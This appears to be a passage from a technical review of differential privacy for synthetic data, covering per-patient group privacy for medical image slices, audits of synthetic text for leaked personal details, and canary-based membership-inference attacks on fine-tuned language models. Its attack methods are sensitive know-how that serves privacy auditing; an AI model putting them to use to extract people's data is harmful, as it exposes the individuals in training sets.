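An organisation has to say whether it defined ε by replacing a record or by adding or removing one, because the meaning of ε can differ by a factor of up to two between these definitions.

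The choice between defining privacy by replacing one image and by adding or removing one does not always matter. Three of the methods in the benchmark by Gong and colleagues limit each image's feature vector to a length of one, average the vectors, and add noise to the average. With $m$ images, replacing one moves the average by at most $2/m$, and so does adding or removing one. The same noise therefore gives the same ε under both definitions.

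Hoefler and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the two datasets differ by swapping one image for another of the same class. They treat class labels as public and add no noise to the number of images in each class. That is reasonable for photographs of everyday objects. If the classes were diagnoses, the guarantee would protect what a patient's scan looks like but not the patient's diagnosis. They also outline how to protect the labels, which a hospital would need to do.

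The stated ε also covers only the steps the organisation counted. Privacy budgets add up, so if a hospital trains five generators on the same records at ε = 2 each and publishes the best, the total can be as high as 10. If it chooses the best by looking at real records without adding noise, the release has no finite ε.

### Slices and patients

The unit of protection is whatever counts as one "record" in the definition of differential privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues call this choice paramount for understanding a guarantee. With medical images, the software usually treats each image as a record, but it is the patient who needs protection.

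Suppose a patient contributed $k$ slices, and let $D_0$ be the dataset without them. Adding the slices one at a time gives a chain of datasets $D_1, D_2, \ldots, D_k$, in which each differs from the one before by a single record. The definition of differential privacy applies at every link of the chain, so, leaving δ aside,

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \cdots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0) \in S].$$

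This result is called group privacy. A guarantee of ε for one slice becomes a guarantee of $k\varepsilon$ for a patient with $k$ slices.

The ImageCLEF models reported as trained with DP-SGD have ε = 5.64 per slice. With about 67 slices per patient, the bound for a patient is 67 × 5.64, or about 378. A release could then be up to $e^{378}$ times as likely with the patient's data as without it. That factor has 165 digits, so the bound gives the patient no meaningful privacy guarantee.

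The failure allowance δ becomes too large to be useful even sooner. For three slices it grows from δ to $\delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon})$. If δ were one in 100,000 for a single slice, it would be about 0.8 for three, close to the value of 1 at which the guarantee rules out nothing.

The figure of 378 is an upper limit. The real leakage may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show that it is. Spreading a budget of ε = 1 over 67 slices would leave about 0.015 for each, which would probably ruin the images. It is better to treat each patient as one record. The software then limits the combined contribution of all of a patient's slices at each training step and adds noise scaled to that limit. The drawback is that the contest data then has 149 records, one per patient, instead of 10,000 slices, so the hospital needs much more noise relative to the signal.

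An attack has to use the same unit, with all of a patient's slices scored together.

### Auditing only what will be published

An organisation that publishes only synthetic records can audit those records directly, as Amin and colleagues do when they count matches with people in the training data and with people held back. A coin toss decides each person's group, so if the generator learned nothing about individuals, about half the matches should belong to people in the training group. Under ε-differential privacy, the expected share is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. If $A$ is the observed share minus a margin for chance, then

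$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

The team asked a large language model to rewrite the records in the Postings dataset without copying sentences or including personal details. The rewritten text still contained 121 personal details that each belonged to only one person, and 116 of them (96%) came from the training group. The margin reduces this share to 83.6%, so ε is at least $\ln(0.836/0.164)$, or about 1.6.

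The team also scored each person as a whole in three searches, based on personal details, copied phrases and similarity of meaning. The table slightly overstates the evidence because it shows only the largest of the three lower bounds on ε.

| Dataset | Rewritten by a language model | Fine-tuned model, no privacy | Fine-tuned with DP-SGD, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times comments | 5.28 | – | – |
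| Tweets | 5.01 | – | – |
| Postings | 2.73 | – | – |
| Finance | 2.04 | 3.24 | 0 |
| Panorama (invented personal details) | 1.65 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Panorama+ (invented personal details) | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0 |

Telling a language model to leave out personal details did not reliably protect people. The audit result also depended on what the auditor searched for. On the newspaper comments, searching for personal details gave a bound of 0, and searching for copied phrases gave 0.65. Searching for similar meaning gave 5.28, because the model had reworded the comments but kept their content.

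The zeros for DP-SGD are encouraging, but they don't rule out a leak. On Panorama+, the search found no matching details or phrases in the DP-SGD text, so it had almost nothing to test. For comparison, Amin and colleagues ran another audit, which plants canaries, and it reached an AUC of 0.56 on the same kind of text. That leak is small but statistically significant, and it is well within what ε = 10 allows.

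Mitchell and colleagues looked for subtler traces, reasoning that a canary may slightly change the choice of words across the whole synthetic set even if no single email resembles it. They planted ten copies each of 3,000 canaries in the Enron emails and held out another 3,000. They fine-tuned a language model on the emails without differential privacy and used it to write 100,000 synthetic emails. Then they trained a second model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned the planted canaries a higher probability than the original model did.

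At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 32.7% of the best canaries when each had ten copies, but only 2.4% when each had three. A text with ten copies is roughly comparable to a patient with ten similar slices, so in practice exposure can grow quickly with the number of records per person.

The write-up's pseudocode lists the planted canaries as an input when training the second model, which would make the test circular. But the text describes training on the synthetic emails alone, and the weak result with three copies suggests that the team did this.

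### What a result proves

If the measured ε is higher than the stated one, the privacy claim is wrong, at the chosen level of confidence. The audit does not show whether the fault lies in the code, the proof or the description of the method. Annamalai and colleagues had to read the source code to find the causes. The audit also does not show that an outsider could exploit the fault, since the test may have used a dataset of two people.

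A measured ε slightly above the stated one can be due to chance. The team measured 2.01 for one PrivBayes program with a stated ε of 2, with a spread of 0.35 between repeats, and did not count it as a violation.

A passed audit proves much less than a failed one. When the team tested the older PrivBayes library at a stated ε of 10, it passed even though the true value was about 20. The test used 2,000 runs, which cannot show an ε above roughly 5.6, so any program that claims 10 will pass, however faulty it is. For methods that add Gaussian noise, a different calculation can measure much larger values, and the team used it to report an ε of 35.8 for DPWGAN. That calculation does not apply to PrivBayes, which uses another kind of noise.

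Amin and colleagues argue that passing an audit is still informative if the audit searched for the kinds of disclosure the organisation worries about and found few actual ones. This is a fair argument for specific worries, such as leaked phone numbers. It is weaker for membership inference, because an attacker can use any trace of a person's data.

Mitchell and colleagues consider low measured leakage necessary but often not sufficient. They ran an older attack, which looks at pairs of neighbouring words, on the same synthetic emails. It identified 1.5% of the planted canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, barely better than guessing. A company that had run only the older attack would have passed this release, even though the newer attack identified almost a third of the canaries.
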